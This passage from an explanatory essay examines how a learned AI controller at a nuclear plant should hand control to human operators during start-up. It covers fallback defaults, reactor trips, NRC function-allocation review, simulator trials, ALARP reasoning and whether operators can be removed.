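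If the AI controller stopped controlling the reactor as soon as it requested a handover, nobody would be in control until the operator responded. With the hypothetical response times used earlier, this gap would last more than a minute for half of all crews. The controller therefore has to request the handover while it can still control the reactor, and keep doing so until the operator accepts. Designers can make the four minutes' notice from the feedwater example a fixed requirement and test every retrained version of the controller against it.

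Sometimes the old controller can't safely keep control. At Rancho Seco, the controller had no power. At Arkansas, the controller was working but had a false reading, so it made things worse the longer it stayed in control. A human operator may have collapsed at the panel. It is less clear whether a learned controller should give up control in unfamiliar conditions, because its commands might still be better than none.

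The plant then needs a simple backup until the operator takes over. A conventional controller with its own sensor could hold the coolant temperature steady, or the equipment could stop the dilution and leave the rods where they are. Either could give the operator several minutes to respond, but neither is a lasting solution, because xenon builds up over the following hours and clean water already in the pipes may still reach the core. The backup must work without whatever has just failed, unlike the manual controls at Rancho Seco.

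If nobody has accepted control even then, the plant needs a final default action, and its designers have to decide how long it should wait before taking that action. In the earlier example of false alarms, there were about ten takeover requests a year, nearly all false. With the same response times, a reactor that trips after two minutes without an answer would trip about once a year, while one that waits five minutes would trip about once in 30 years. A plant that can safely wait five minutes should do so, since each trip loses a day's output and stresses the equipment.

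### What a reactor trip leaves to be done

A trip is a good final default if the rods can enter the core, if stopping the reaction improves the situation, and if something is ready to remove the decay heat. Whether a trip meets these conditions can depend on where earlier control actions have left the rods, as Chernobyl showed.

In the Westinghouse design, two groups of control rods must be fully withdrawn whenever the reactor is running, and the other two may enter the core only to a certain depth. This leaves enough rod outside the core to shut the reactor down by a sufficient margin when the rods drop. A learned controller might push the rods deeper, so a separate device should enforce the depth limit.

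After the trip, the operators or automatic systems still have several things to control:

- Auxiliary feedwater has to replace the water that boils away in the steam generators.
- The steam needs somewhere to go, normally through valves into the condenser.
- Somebody has to check the boron. The learned controller has been diluting it, and the chain reaction gets stronger as the coolant cools, so the operators may have to add boron before they cool the plant further.
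- Adding boron can push more coolant into the holding tank, which may already be nearly full.

The waste-water gap could thus later cause a problem with reactor power. If the crew learns only that the reactor has tripped, it has to work out how much the controller diluted the coolant. The controller's last record of the plant's state should therefore be on a display that still works after the controller has failed.

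The timing of the trip also matters because a trip at 15 percent power leaves little decay heat after a long refuelling outage but far more after months at full power. The default looks identical in the design documents in both cases.

Some functions can resume without anybody having to remember to restore them. During a normal start-up, operators block one of the signals that start the emergency cooling, because the coolant pressure is still low. Once the pressure rises above 1,915 pounds per square inch, the block is removed automatically. Designers should look for similar arrangements wherever a transfer of control suspends a protection.

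### Reviewing who does what

American reviewers would judge the start-up design partly by its function allocation, the process of deciding whether people or machines perform each function. NUREG-0711 requires the company to identify the functions needed for safety and explain how they are divided. The company must also consider people's duty to monitor the automation, detect its failures and take manual control when necessary. Meeting these requirements would produce much of the table of duties.

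It might still miss the tank. The guide's examples of safety functions are control of the chain reaction, the integrity of the containment and the amount of water in the coolant system, and a company that started from these examples could easily leave out waste.

Higgins and colleagues examined how well the NRC's guidance would work for adaptive automation. They found that much of it was based on the assumption that the operator's role stays the same. It also gave reviewers too little help in judging the triggers for a change or how long each arrangement should last, which are central questions for a handover.

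The NRC has since updated its companion guide on control-room displays and controls, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). According to the guide's summary, several sections changed, but the automation section received only general editing. The guide also still refers reviewers to the 2012 edition of NUREG-0711. The gaps that Higgins and colleagues found in 2020 therefore probably remain.

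Dickerson and colleagues, who work for the NRC, reviewed 123 papers on function allocation and levels of automation. Of these, 111 discussed how to keep people involved, and all of those favoured changing the division of work during operation over keeping it fixed. Most also recommended letting the person decide when it changes. This agreement is a little surprising, given how much the experiments on takeovers conflict. If plants follow this advice, the transfer protocol will have to be quick enough for everyday use.

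Function allocation can show that each duty has an owner with the right information, but someone still has to test whether a learned controller will perform the duties assigned to it.

### Trials with real crews

Crews would next carry out the start-up in a simulator. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes how companies use realistic normal and abnormal scenarios to check that operators can do their work on the complete design. The scenarios here would include a refused transfer, a jammed switch, a nearly full tank and a controller that goes wrong without alerting the crew.

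Such trials are useful for finding faults in a design. If even one crew doesn't notice who is controlling the dilution, that is reason enough to change the display. But the trials provide only weak evidence that failures are rare. If 20 crews all succeed, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/20, or 15 percent. Most plants have far fewer than 20 crews, and repeating the trial with the same crew provides less information than running it with a new one.

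Dickerson and colleagues suggest testing early designs on simplified simulators, where large numbers of non-experts could try different ways of dividing the work. This could help test simple steps, such as noticing which controller is in charge of the rods. It would be less useful for testing whether people understand a reactor well enough to take over.

A learned controller adds another difficulty if its developers trained it in the same simulator used for the trials. Suppose the simulator mixes clean water into the coolant too quickly. The controller will perform well in the trials, but in the real plant, where the water mixes more slowly, it may respond to the small initial effect by adding too much. The developers should therefore test it on a simulator built by a different team, and then at low power on the real reactor. The results will apply only to the version they tested.

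### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task, given the time, training, displays and other conditions. For the start-up, it could compare a two-minute wait for acceptance with a five-minute one, or show that the plan depends too heavily on one busy operator.

Bye thinks that most modern methods will still work with AI because they start from the person's task. He suspects that AI may not introduce new kinds of failure beyond those of ordinary automation, because the person's role matters, not how engineers built the machine. This seems right for accepting control, since an operator needs much the same time to find the rod switch whether AI or ordinary automation was controlling the rods.

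An analyst has to know when the controller will signal that an operator needs to step in, how much warning it will give and what state it will leave the plant in. For a learned controller, this information has to come from tests, and human reliability analysis can't supply it.

### The British test

British law requires a company to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually express this as making the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The company has to show that it has taken every reasonable precaution, and that any further one would cost grossly more than the safety it would buy. Mascherona and colleagues divide the work for a handover into four parts:

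1. Find the possible causes of an unsafe handover and deal with them.
2. Apply established good practice.
3. Add safety margins and independent defences for causes that nobody has found.
4. Where necessary, calculate the remaining risk and compare it with numerical limits.

The fourth part matters because a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be too high. If no affordable precaution would make a dangerous machine safe enough, the company shouldn't run it.

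The tank is an easy case. A company would find it hard to justify leaving out a level switch that stops the dilution, because the switch is cheap compared with cleaning up a spill. Deciding how much testing the learned controller needs would be much harder, because good practice for such controllers barely exists and nobody can say how much risk another million simulated runs would remove.

The test also raises the question of whether the plant needs a learned controller at all, which function allocation and simulator trials can easily miss. Operators can already start this reactor with a conventional rod controller and manual dilution. If the learned controller only saves an hour, the company would have to explain why using the older method isn't a reasonable precaution. It would have a stronger case if the learned controller also prevented mistakes that crews make now.

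### Could the plant do without the operator?

Effort spent on designing the handover may seem misplaced, because a failed handover does no harm if independent protection shuts the reactor down and passive cooling removes the heat. Designers could then remove the operator, which would eliminate both the handover problem and mistakes like those the operators made at Three Mile Island.

This is a serious argument, and parts of it are already common practice. According to Dickerson and colleagues, when a steam generator tube breaks, the protection system normally trips the reactor by itself, and natural circulation can carry heat away from the fuel without anyone controlling the flow. In their account, people isolate the damaged steam generator, but automation could take over those steps too.

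How far the argument holds depends on whether the protection is independent of the controller's failures and whether the operator can switch it off. Suppose that once a year an event occurs that the learned controller can't handle. An operator takes over successfully in 199 of 200 events, and the protection system has to act in the rest. It fails once in 10,000 demands. The table gives the average time between events that neither the operator nor the protection system stops. In the second row, one event in 100 also disables the protection, for example through a shared sensor. In the last column, the operator wrongly switches the protection off in one event in 1,000.

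| | No operator | Operator who can't switch off the protection | Operator who can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent protection | 10,000 years | 2 million years | 1,000 years |
| Protection that shares some faults | 100 years | 20,000 years | 950 years |

These figures are invented, and a faulty shared sensor could mislead the operator too. But the figures show why both sides can point to real accidents. If the protection is independent of the controller, removing an operator who can switch it off makes the plant ten times safer, while removing one who can't makes it 200 times less safe. If the protection shares faults with the controller, the plant is safer with either kind of operator than with none. Designers would usually do better to keep the operator and restrict what that person can switch off.

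In reply to the proposal, Bye argues that some of the designers' assumptions will always turn out to be wrong, so people have to stay in the control loop. He cites the 737 MAX crashes. Dickerson and colleagues give another example. Natural circulation needs no pump, but it can fail if a maintenance worker leaves a valve closed or puts a part back incorrectly. Fukushima's isolation condenser had a similar weakness.

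Morrow and Hughes Green, human-factors psychologists at the NRC, write that humans will still have a role in new plants, but that role is changing. They warn that an unclear division of responsibilities can cause hesitation or conflicting actions at critical moments. They also distinguish autonomous plants where operators may have to step in when something unexpected happens from those where operators can do little more than shut the reactor down. The second kind largely avoids the handover problem, because operators don't need to understand what the controller has recently been doing before they shut the reactor down.

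Bye and the two psychologists all study people at work, so one would expect them to see a continuing need for people. But Bye acknowledges the weak point in his own case. He asks whether someone who has only monitored for a long time can still intervene, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". If not, the operator provides much less protection than the middle column of the table suggests.

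The reply also doesn't show that every plant needs someone in a control room who can take over within minutes. Somebody has to deal with the consequences if design assumptions fail, but a very small reactor that can cool itself for days, whatever its controller does, might need only a remote shutdown button and a repair team. Bye himself thinks full autonomy could be acceptable for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a plant in a remote underground site. The case for removing the operator is convincing for plants like these, provided somebody tests the passive cooling and looks after the used fuel.

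For a large plant, Bye and the NRC's staff have the better argument. A large plant produces much more decay heat, its passive systems may need help after a few days, and a mistaken assumption could affect a whole region. Most of today's large reactors also need pumps and electricity to stay cool. If the AI-assisted start-up went wrong at one of them, the trip would stop the chain reaction, but somebody would still have to manage the feedwater, the boron and a tank with perhaps 500 gallons of room left.
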